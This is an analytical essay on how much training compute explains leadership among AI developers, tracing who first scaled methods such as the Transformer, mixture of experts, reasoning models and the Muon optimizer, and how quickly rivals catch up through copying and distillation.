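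The frontier result also depends on the slope of 0.79, but the slope was 0.47 among the 61 larger models from major developers. With that lower slope, compute would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points. If GPT-4.5 also took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, rather than the study's implausibly high figure, compute's contribution would fall to 1.3 points, or about half of the total. These may be underestimates, since errors in the compute figures for closed models tend to flatten the slope. Compute was probably the largest single cause of progress at the frontier, but 80% to 90% looks like the high end for its share.

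The study is least informative about the companies that matter most here. It estimates that OpenAI is about ten times and Anthropic about nine times as efficient as small developers, but the margins of error are so wide that neither may have had any advantage. Microsoft and Nvidia have the highest estimates. Mertens and his colleagues count the use of "teacher models" as part of a developer's technique, so a company that trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation) looks very skilful, even though somebody had to pay to train the larger model.

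The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. Most entries come from a public leaderboard that includes many modified versions of the same model, and 770 entries derive from 211 originals. The data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, because the equation has no term for the compute a model uses while answering. When the researchers added the ten excluded reasoning models, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on training compute. On a harder mathematics test, compute's share at the frontier was about 75%, and models from the same developer differed even more in efficiency than on MMLU-Pro.

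### Rankings in 2026

The developers with the most hardware did not have the best models in 2026. Anthropic used perhaps 60% to 75% as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and probably less than Google DeepMind. Yet Cain (2026) writes in *China has subverted the AI race* that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, was briefly the most capable model in the world. In May, Epoch AI judged that Google DeepMind was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in agentic coding, where a model does programming work on its own. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented and was still spending heavily to catch up.

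A ranking by largest training run gives a similar result. The seven largest in Our World in Data's chart all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, and none belong to Anthropic. This evidence is limited because about half of the notable models have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. Anthropic may have done runs just as large that outsiders can't measure.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI shows an even bigger mismatch between compute and capability. When it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Cain reports, independent evaluators placed the model third on a leading capability index, behind two American systems. At least one of the American companies with far more compute must therefore have ranked below it. Rankings at launch can change within weeks, though, and a single index may not capture every advantage of having more compute.

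Wang puts the American lead over Chinese developers at six to nine months, which is shorter than the compute gap alone would suggest. A developer with a seventh of the leader's compute should be ten months behind if efficiency improves tenfold a year, and 17 months behind if it improves fourfold. The national compute ratio may exaggerate the gap between individual developers, because American compute is divided among more large companies. Chinese developers may also be unusually efficient, or may be learning from the leaders' models.

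These cases suggest that a twofold or even larger disadvantage in compute isn't decisive, at least for a while. They don't show that a company could lead with very little compute, because all the developers near the top have a lot. Microsoft and Amazon show that owning millions of chips doesn't produce a leading model unless the owner also has a strong research group and gives it the chips.

A good model can also bring its developer more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it soon agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of Colossus 2. Based on end-2025 totals, moving Colossus 1 alone would raise Anthropic's compute from about 1.5 times xAI's to almost four times. Much of Anthropic's later compute came from the success of its models, so the later figures alone don't show that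 having more compute put it ahead of xAI.

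## Which developers first scaled past methods

Having the most compute would matter most if the developer that had it were also the first to use each new method at scale. Of five recent methods, the developer with the most compute was the first to scale at most two.

### The Transformer

In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*, a Google paper by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, introduced the Transformer. The leading language networks before it were recurrent, so they read a text one word at a time. Each step had to wait for the one before, so extra chips did little to speed up work on a single text. A Transformer compares all the words with each other at once, which makes better use of many chips. Google's own translation tests were small, and the biggest model took 3.5 days to train.

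Anyone could read the paper, and several companies soon built larger versions of its model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) lists the record sizes, set by OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft: 100 million parameters and then 300 million in 2018, 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 11 billion in 2019, and 17 billion in early 2020. In May 2020, nearly three years after the original paper, OpenAI published GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Its training took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, 9.5 times as much as Google's 11-billion-parameter T5.

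T5 was one of the largest training runs of its time, so Google arguably scaled its own method first. But OpenAI was the first to scale far beyond everyone else, and it didn't have the most hardware. It trained GPT-3 on part of a cluster provided by Microsoft, which had itself stopped at 17 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's size. Google almost certainly had more compute than OpenAI too. Training GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million, which any of these companies could have paid.

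OpenAI's researchers were more confident than others that a much larger model would be worth the money. Some had argued that more scale was "not the path forward", because doubling a model's size from 8 billion to 17 billion parameters had raised accuracy by only 1.5% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. GPT-3 then beat the previous best score on that test by 8 percentage points.

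The faith rested on experiments. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had measured how loss falls with size, data and compute, and published the results in January 2020. All ten authors of that paper also worked on GPT-3. Their rivals could read the same results four months before GPT-3 came out, but people who have run an experiment themselves are probably quicker to stake millions of dollars on it. (Part of their advice, on how to divide compute between model size and text, later turned out to be wrong. The bet paid off anyway.)

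GPT-3 was a big bet for OpenAI. A bug left some test questions in its training data, and OpenAI didn't retrain the model because a second run would have cost too much. The seven smaller models OpenAI trained for comparison used about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP in total, more than T5 used.

After GPT-3, this faith became more common. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports on a workshop about GPT-3, where several participants expected performance to keep improving as models got much larger. Other developers soon matched GPT-3's size. The Israeli company AI21 announced Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, in August 2021, and Microsoft and Nvidia announced a model with 530 billion that October.

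### Mixture of experts

Mixture-of-experts models use only a few of their sub-networks at a time. The idea behind them goes back to *Adaptive mixtures of local experts* (Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton, 1991), which *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) cites. The version in today's language models comes from *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues), which Google researchers published in January 2017, five months before the Transformer. Geoffrey Hinton co-wrote the 1991 and 2017 papers.

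For an input x, the layer computes

output = G₁(x) × E₁(x) + G₂(x) × E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x) × Eₙ(x)

Each E is an expert, and each G is a weight computed by a small "gating" network. The gating network sets most of the weights to zero, and the model skips the experts with zero weight. The model can therefore have far more parameters without doing more computation per word.

In one test, a model with 4,096 experts, four of them active at a time, had 24% lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than models doing the same amount of computation. It also beat the best published result after the same number of passes through the data, using 6% of the computation per word. The main language runs used 16 or 32 Nvidia K40 chips for up to two days. The training times and chip speeds imply that these runs used between 6 × 10^17 and 8 × 10^18 FLOP. The translation tests were larger. By Vaswani and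 colleagues' count, the biggest used 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about five times as much as the biggest original Transformer.

Shazeer and colleagues wanted to train a model with a trillion parameters and thought that more hardware would be enough. Google took four years to reach that size, with *Switch Transformers* (2021). One reason for the delay is that experts use chips inefficiently in small clusters. If the gating network picks four of 4,096 experts for each of the 1,024 examples on a chip, each expert receives only about one example, but chips need large batches to run efficiently. Google pooled the examples from many chips, so 256 chips would give each expert about 256 examples. A developer with a large, well-connected cluster can therefore use more experts efficiently than one with a few machines.

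Training could also go wrong because the gating network tended to send work to the same few experts, which then learned faster and received even more of it. *Switch Transformers* offered a simpler design and reported that sparse models (those with inactive experts) outperformed dense ones (those that use every parameter) for the same computation and time. It also discussed why so few people were using sparse models yet.

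Google's GLaM, from December 2021, is the clearest candidate for the first full-scale use. Du, Huang and colleagues (2021) report in *GLaM* that the model had 1.2 trillion parameters, did better than GPT-3 on average across 29 language tasks, and took a third of the energy to train. Only 95 billion of its parameters were active for each token, according to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022). Some of the energy saving came from better hardware rather than the method, since GPT-3 was trained on Nvidia's V100s and GLaM on Google's newer TPUv4 chips.

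GLaM was also Google's published answer to GPT-3, which had come out 19 months earlier. Meta researchers released their own study of the method, *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021), the same month as GLaM. OpenAI may have been working on the method too, but it has kept details of GPT-4 secret, so outsiders can't tell when it first used experts.

Mixture of experts then became especially important to developers with less hardware. All five of DeepSeek's entries in Barnett's catalogue date from 2024. One, from January, divided the experts more finely, and another, from August, balanced the work among them in a new way. Meta, which had much more compute, trained Llama 3 as a dense model that year.

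### Reasoning models

OpenAI announced o1, the first widely available reasoning model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, in September 2024. It has not published how much compute it used to find the method. Epoch AI estimates that training o1 took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but calls this a speculative guess. Epoch assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the later training added little compute.

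DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the figure for o1. Most of the compute in both estimates went into the models that the two companies started from, so the tenfold difference is weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning either company did.

OpenAI had plenty of compute and already had the strong starting model that this kind of training needs. It also knew the method worked before anyone outside the company did. But DeepSeek had earlier work of its own to build on. In February 2024, it had published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1.

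These are announcement dates, and the order of discovery could be different. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. It thinks OpenAI had probably finished the model some time before announcing it. Google or Anthropic could have been running similar experiments in 2024 without telling anyone.

### Muon

The optimizer Muon began as an entry in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model must reach a fixed loss, matching a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2. The record table in *modded nanogpt* shows that Keller Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein introduced Muon on 4 October 2024, cutting the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. That run would cost about $7 at $2 per chip-hour and use about 3 × 10^18 FLOP at 25% utilisation, less than was used to train the original Transformer.

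The usual optimizer, AdamW, sets the size of each parameter's change separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. It averages the recent gradients (which point towards lower loss) into a matrix M, which has the form

M = U × Σ × Vᵀ

where U and V contain directions and Σ contains their strengths. Muon discards the strengths and uses approximately U × Vᵀ as the update, so that a few strong directions don't drown out the rest. Jordan, in *Muon optimizer*, says that the method uses training data over 30% more efficiently, for less than 3% extra time.

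The Chinese company Moonshot scaled Muon up in February 2025. Jianlin Su, a co-author of Moonshot's paper who had earlier co-invented rotary embeddings, had praised the method in a 2024 blog post, which *Muon* (2025) cites. According to *MuonAll* (2025), scaling Muon up required two changes, which were to gradually shrink the parameters during training, as AdamW does, and to adjust the size of the updates. Moonshot's test model used 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, which works out to 10^23 FLOP, or about $230,000.

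Two months later, it was still unclear whether Muon would work at much larger sizes. *Dion* (2025) calculated that on a model the size of the largest Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, Muon's own arithmetic would become a bottleneck. In theory it would add only 0.5% to the training computation, but the existing software made many chips repeat the same calculations.

Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025, nine months after the speed record. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them at a time, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. These figures imply about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a million times more than the record run. The main new problem was a "logit explosion" (*Read on Kimi-K2*, 2025), in which the scores the model uses to compare words grow out of control. Moonshot added a step that limits these scores, and the training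 loss never spiked.

*Dion3* (2026) attributes part of this success to luck. The software Moonshot used happened to store data in a way that suited Muon. K2 is also a mixture-of-experts model made of many small matrices, which limits the extra arithmetic Muon requires. A developer with a dense model and different software would have found Muon harder to use at scale.

K2 used less than a tenth of the compute of even a low estimate for GPT-4.5, so it was not one of the largest training runs of its time. If scaling a method strictly means using it in one of the largest runs, Moonshot was the first to use Muon in a very large model but not the first to scale it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally don't reveal which optimizers they use, so one of them may have scaled Muon earlier, or none of them may have done so at all.

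Muon spread quickly among open developers. Z.ai used it to train GLM-4.5, released later in July 2025, and NVIDIA lists GLM-5 as another model trained with it. In July 2026, *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reported that the training recipes of leading open models had converged on Muon. The same month, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reported that Muon matched or beat AdamW in runs of about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixtieth of the compute Moonshot had used a year earlier.

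### Kimi Delta Attention in 2026

Moonshot also provides a case from 2026. In ordinary attention, a model keeps a record of every earlier token and consults it for each new one, so long texts take a lot of computation. Kimi Delta Attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each token. This brings back something like the recurrence that the Transformer removed, but in a form that chips can train in parallel. Moonshot introduced the method in October 2025 in the paper *Kimi Linear*.

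Nine months later, Moonshot used it in Kimi K3. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active at a time, and can handle up to a million tokens of text. Of the model's 93 layers, 69 use the new method and 24 use full attention, so only about a quarter need memory that grows with the text.

If K3 learned from as much text as K2, its training took about 10^25 FLOP. That would be roughly 1% of the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra, although K3 ranked near the top at its launch. Moonshot was first only with its own version of the idea, since Nvidia's Nemotron models also combine attention with layers that use a fixed-size memory. Closed developers may do something similar.

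| Method | Found by | First large-scale use | Compute of that developer | Next developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, June 2017, 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP for the largest model | OpenAI, GPT-3, May 2020, 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | High, but probably below Google's | Others within 15 months, including AI21 with Jurassic-1 |
| Mixture of experts | Google, January 2017 (idea from 1991), up to 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP per model | Google, GLaM, December 2021, FLOP not given | At or near the top | Meta, a large study in the same month |
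| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | OpenAI, date and compute undisclosed | OpenAI, o1, September 2024, about 4 × 10^25 FLOP (speculative) | Near the top | DeepSeek, R1, 4 months later, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Muon | Jordan and others, October 2024, about 3 × 10^18 FLOP for the record run | Moonshot, Kimi K2, July 2025, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Low | Z.ai, GLM-4.5, in the same month |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Moonshot, October 2025, no estimate | Moonshot, Kimi K3, July 2026, perhaps 10^25 FLOP | Low | None known |

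### What decided who went first

Hardware mattered most for mixture of experts, because the method needed many well-connected chips to run efficiently. But Google had such chips for years before GLaM, so hardware can't explain the whole delay. Developers could also get steadily better results by making dense models bigger.

The first developer of reasoning models knew something that others didn't, whereas the Transformer was public knowledge and developers differed mainly in whether they believed scaling it would work. Google also had a search business to protect and OpenAI didn't. That may help explain why Google was slow to release a chatbot, but it is a weaker explanation for who trained the largest model, because Google was training and publishing large language models throughout these years.

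Moonshot had Su, but it probably also acted out of necessity. *Read on Kimi-K2* explains that Moonshot gave K2 half as many attention heads (the parts that compare words) as DeepSeek-V3. Doubling them would have lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2% but added 83% to the computation needed to run the model on long texts. A company that makes this kind of trade has a strong reason to try an optimizer that might halve its training compute.

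A simple calculation shows how willingness to bet differs from having compute. Suppose a run with the proven method costs C, and a run with the new one costs C/g if it works. If it fails, the developer has to pay for the proven run as well. With a probability p of success, and no sign of failure until the end, the expected cost of trying the new method is

C/g + (1 − p) × C

This is less than C if p is greater than 1/g. The developer needs a better than 50% chance of success if the method halves the cost, and at least an 87% chance if the gain is 1.15. The budget cancels out, so developers that care only about average cost should take the same bets whether they are rich or poor.

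A leader that wastes three months on a failed run may lose its lead, while a follower has less to lose because it will probably stay behind anyway if it sticks to the proven recipe. But a rich developer can better afford the intermediate tests that improve the odds. Both benefit from watching the run closely. If a failure becomes obvious after a tenth of the run, the chance of success they need to break even falls to 9% for the method that halves the cost and 40% for the method with a gain of 1.15.

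Estimates of Muon's gain spanned this range. *Muon* found that the optimizer needed about half of AdamW's compute, but *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), which tested models of up to 3.7 billion parameters, found that it saved only 10% to 15% of training text. A developer that trusted the first result had good reason to switch sooner than one that trusted the second, whatever hardware they owned.

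### Whether major methods come from compute-rich developers

Epoch AI argues that many of the most notable innovations came from the developers with the most compute. The Transformer, mixture of experts and reasoning models support this, but Muon, Kimi Delta Attention and AdamW don't. AdamW came from a German university in 2017, and Barnett estimates that its experiments used 1.76 × 10^19 FLOP, which would cost about $40 at today's rental prices.

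Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue, but not all of those companies were compute-rich. Five of the innovations came from DeepSeek and four from smaller companies in China, Britain, Canada and Singapore. The other 20, or 56% of all 36, came from large American companies and their laboratories. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work, which probably inflates DeepSeek's count. Without DeepSeek's five, the large American companies' share is 20 out of 31, or 65%. Compute-rich developers therefore produced a majority of these methods, though a much smaller one than companies as a whole did.

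Counting the methods leaves out how important each one was. Epoch AI points out that a new method rarely makes up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, and that reasoning, which might be an exception, came from OpenAI. Muon's gain was at most about twofold. None of the methods here from outside the compute-rich companies has clearly been worth as much as the Transformer, although one changed how most leading open models are trained.

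### Methods that nobody scaled

All five histories are about methods that worked. They leave out methods that nobody tried at scale and methods that a closed developer tried in secret and abandoned. In 2020, Łukasz Kaiser, one of the Transformer's inventors, co-wrote a paper on Reformer, a more efficient kind of Transformer. No developer has announced a leading model based on it. Reformer may have failed at scale, or nobody with enough hardware may have tested it properly.

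This gap in the record probably makes compute-rich developers look more inventive than they are, because an inventor with a large cluster can scale its own idea, while an outsider has to persuade someone else to scale it. Suppose rich developers as a group find ten methods, poor developers find ten equally good ones, and the rich developers scale five of their own and two of the others. Five of the seven methods in use, or 71%, would then come from rich developers, although they found only half of the original twenty.

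A list of first uses drawn from published cases will overrepresent open developers, because Moonshot and DeepSeek describe their training in detail and OpenAI and Anthropic mostly don't.

Large developers also have good reasons to ignore most small-scale results. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* compared optimizers after tuning each one carefully, and found smaller gains than their inventors had claimed. The ranking of two optimizers could also reverse in a longer run. Muon and similar methods still gave a speed-up of 30% to 40% over a well-tuned AdamW, measured in training steps. The speed contest had helped Muon pass such scrutiny early, because rivals had already tuned the baseline and anyone could repeat the run for a few dollars. Many other methods have no cheap, public test like this, and a good one may go unadopted for years, as mixture of experts did.

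## How fast rivals follow

Developers can ignore a good method for years, but once one of them makes it work at scale, others usually have something similar within months. To catch up, a rival has to learn that the method works, figure out how to use it, get enough hardware and train a model.

### The parts of the delay

A developer can look for hardware while it is still working out the method, so its delay is roughly

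delay = time to find out + the longer of (time to work out the method, time to get hardware) + time to train

Rivals learn about a published method the day it comes out, and often learn about a secret one when its owner starts selling a product that uses it. OpenAI kept much of o1's training secret, but anyone could see that the model worked. Anson Ho, in an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has done something, others know it is possible and put more effort into it. DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI announced o1, and Anthropic may have reproduced the method in two weeks. Ho allows about three months for a new training run.

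Hardware can take much longer. A one-gigawatt data-centre campus takes one to two years to build and costs about $45 billion. Based on OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, a gigawatt powers about 900,000 H100-equivalents. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the largest developer keeps pace with that, it will have three to eleven times its current compute by the time a newcomer who sets out to match it today opens a campus.

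Suppose an outsider proves a new method on a small cluster and starts building a large one, and a large developer takes a month to notice the method and three more to work out the details.

| Step | Outsider who invented the method | Large developer that copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Find out that it works | – | 1 month |
| Work out how | – | 3 months |
| Get hardware | 12 to 24 months | – |
| Train | 3 months | 3 months |
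| Total | 15 to 27 months | 7 months |

The large developer finishes 8 to 20 months before the inventor. To finish first, the inventor would have to hide the method for at least 9 months, and possibly 21, after starting to build, while asking investors for tens of billions of dollars.

An outsider can lead without new hardware if the method's gain is larger than the gap in compute. For example, an outsider with a hundredth of the large developer's compute and a method that gives a 1,000-fold gain would have the better model until the large developer copied the method. A tenfold gain would not be enough for it to lead, and Muon's gain was at most twofold.

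An outsider can also rent chips, if anyone has enough to spare, or partner with a company that owns them, as OpenAI did with Microsoft. Government policy can suddenly shorten or lengthen the wait. US export rules announced in January 2026 could let Chinese companies buy 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026). An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips would provide about half the computing power OpenAI was using at the time. Chinese customs officials initially blocked the imports.

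A follower that has trained a good model can still run out of hardware to serve it. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot planned to release the model's parameters ten days after the launch, which would let other companies run K3 on their own chips. That would help meet demand for K3, but it would not give Moonshot more compute to train its next model.

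Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army researcher writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of the bomb has been in textbooks for decades, but only nine countries have built one, because enriched uranium is hard to get and easy to keep from others. Dotterrer argues that AI ideas now cross borders in weeks or months and that chips are on sale around the world, so the advantage goes to whoever puts ideas to use fastest. His argument fits a cluster of a few thousand chips better than a gigawatt campus, because the hardware for the largest runs still takes longer to copy than the idea.

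### Inventing faster than the leaders

Ho asks how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up with them. It could invent new methods faster than they do, copy theirs, or train on the outputs of their models (distillation). Only faster invention could put it ahead, though copying and distillation might bring it close enough to overtake the leaders later.

Ho doubts that compute-poor developers invent faster. The leaders have more compute for experiments and can pay researchers more. He estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and that the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living.

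High pay doesn't guarantee a monopoly on talent, however. Nearly all of the roughly 200 people credited on DeepSeek's R1 had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China, according to an analysis that Dotterrer cites. Moonshot's work on Muon and Kimi Delta Attention also shows that a company with little compute can get a useful method into a large model first. But to make up for a tenfold gap in compute this way, such a company would have to find several useful methods and keep the leaders from using them.

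### Copying a method from the outside

The best-documented case of copying a method from partial information comes from biology. In late 2020 Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes far better than earlier programs. Within about seven months, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team published it in July 2021, on the same day that DeepMind published the full details of AlphaFold 2. Until then the team had known the outline of DeepMind's design, including its use of attention, but not the exact architecture, loss functions or training tricks.

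Their copy was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, averaging 80.3% against 90.2% on a standard measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. Training took four weeks on 64 V100 chips, so most of the seven months presumably went on working out the method. Ho puts the compute at 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about half of what AlphaFold 2 needed. (His figure for AlphaFold 2 is 30 times the one Pilz and colleagues gave for AlphaFold, but even at his figure AlphaFold 2's run would cost only about $7,000 at $2 per chip-hour.) The academics therefore never had to wait for hardware, but someone copying a method that only works in a very large language model would have to.

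Copying a method saves the most money in fields where nearly every idea fails, because the copier doesn't have to test the failures. In the earlier example, a developer tests 1,000 ideas in five stages, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. If half of the ideas fail at each stage, the programme costs about $56 million for each idea that survives. If nine in ten fail at each stage, it costs about $1.1 billion. A rival that knows which idea to test can take it through all five stages for $25 million, which saves a little more than half in the first case and 98% in the second.

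Ho still doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. Even a developer that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would need about three months for its own training run, and the leader would use those months to get further ahead. He also cites an economics paper on how companies benefit from one another's research. It found that a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Ho concedes that market value is a poor proxy for compute, but the effect doesn't look large enough to replace nine tenths of a research budget.

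The leaders also copy from others. They read the academic literature and the papers of Chinese developers, and they can test what they find on far more hardware than those groups have.

### People who change jobs, and theft

A researcher who changes jobs can tell a new employer what the papers leave out, including which ideas failed. People have moved from rich developers to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. Many others go the opposite way, especially from universities to large companies. Ho notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that they are attracted by better access to compute as well as by higher pay.

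This flow of researchers may be weakening. Dotterrer cites a survey in which the share of top AI researchers working in the United States fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%. Fewer researchers were also moving between countries. If that continued, their moves would spread methods across the Pacific more slowly, while rivals in the San Francisco area would still hire from one another. Staff movement probably helps the leaders keep up with each other more than it helps anyone else catch up with them.

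Theft could shorten the delay further, but the thief's gain depends on what is stolen. A thief could run a stolen model immediately and use it to train other models, but wouldn't have instructions for making the next one. Stolen code and training notes would remove most of the time needed to work out a method, but the thief would still have to find the hardware and train the model. A large developer would gain most from the code and notes, while an outsider with few chips would gain most from the model.

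After the parameters of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, programmers around the world produced improved and compressed versions within weeks, Dotterrer writes. This gives some idea of how fast rivals can follow, but Meta had described LLaMA in a paper, so the leak exposed a model, not a secret method. It is unknown how much theft has helped any leading developer, because both the thief and the victim have reasons to keep quiet.

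### Training on a leader's outputs

Distillation is the most promising of Ho's options for a developer short of compute. Instead of finding out how a leader trained its model, the follower asks that model a great many questions and trains its own on the answers. (Specialists use the word more narrowly, for training on the probabilities that the stronger model gives to every possible next token.)

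DeepSeek tested this on its own reasoning model, R1. It used R1 to generate about 800,000 worked examples, around 4 billion tokens, and trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on them. The table gives their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
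|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Training the 32-billion-parameter model once through 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which would cost less than $2,000 at the rental prices used earlier. This excludes the cost of generating the examples and training the original Qwen, but it is very little money for such a large improvement.

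The benefit of distillation varies a lot between tests. Ho estimates that matching the distilled models without distillation would take several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA, and a hundred or more times as much on MATH. The 7-billion-parameter model kept 95% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA, and the smallest model scored little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing. Small models evidently learn ways of solving problems more easily than they learn knowledge.

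There is less evidence on broader abilities. Olmo 3, an open model trained with distillation and other techniques, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. As another rough guide, people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although OpenAI's mini models do noticeably worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge. From such cases, Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a wide range of tasks.

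Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

How far Chinese developers depend on distillation is in dispute. Anthropic has urged US policymakers to disrupt it, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. In the late summer and autumn of 2026, three US security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI all took steps against distillation, and Chinese developers released no flagship model for more than two months. Some observers concluded that the developers couldn't keep up without it. Then Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth in the world. The commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) calls this the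 clearest counterexample to the view that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. The launch counts against the strongest version of that view, but Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro partly on data distilled before the crackdown, and outsiders can't inspect what it used.

Even without a crackdown, distillation has limits. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundredth of its teacher's size could keep the same broad abilities. A follower that wants a strong reasoning model probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, with the practice environments this requires. Leaders can also withhold their best models.

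Ho thinks compute-poor developers probably can't make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage, even by combining distillation, invention and copying. In his view, distillation narrows the gap several-fold, but invention and copying help compute-rich developers at least as much as compute-poor ones. He doesn't rule out an exception, especially if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models, and he describes his evidence as quite limited.

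### Measured lags

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long followers take to catch up. For each important open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), he looked for the first closed model on public sale to score at least as high on an index from Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

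Other researchers have used different tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare models on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its own tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

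| What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its parameters came out (Raschka) | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best open models on a general index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Open models on public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Open models on private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |
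| GLM-5.2 on short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 on long simulated attacks (AISI) | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 on a cybersecurity index, October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart) | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring the lag at different dates. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases something better, which is why K3.1 Pro's lag went from 64 days to 93 even though the model hadn't changed. Customers could use it 11 days before its parameters came out, when the lag was 53 days. The cybersecurity figure for GLM-5.3 measures the lag up to October. The model was out by August 21, when it was four or five months behind the closed models with similar scores, which had appeared in March and April.

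The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. Open models do better on public benchmarks than on private ones, probably because developers can practise for the public ones or because the questions end up in the training data. They also do better on short tasks than on long ones. On one of AISI's long tests, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it, although on short tasks it matched models only four months older. AISI gives its long tests less weight because it has fewer of them.

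The leading models improve in jumps, so a one-point difference in a follower's score can add several months to its measured lag. A follower that scores just above an old flagship is matched with that flagship's successor, while one that scores just below is matched with the old flagship. All these figures also compare public releases, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

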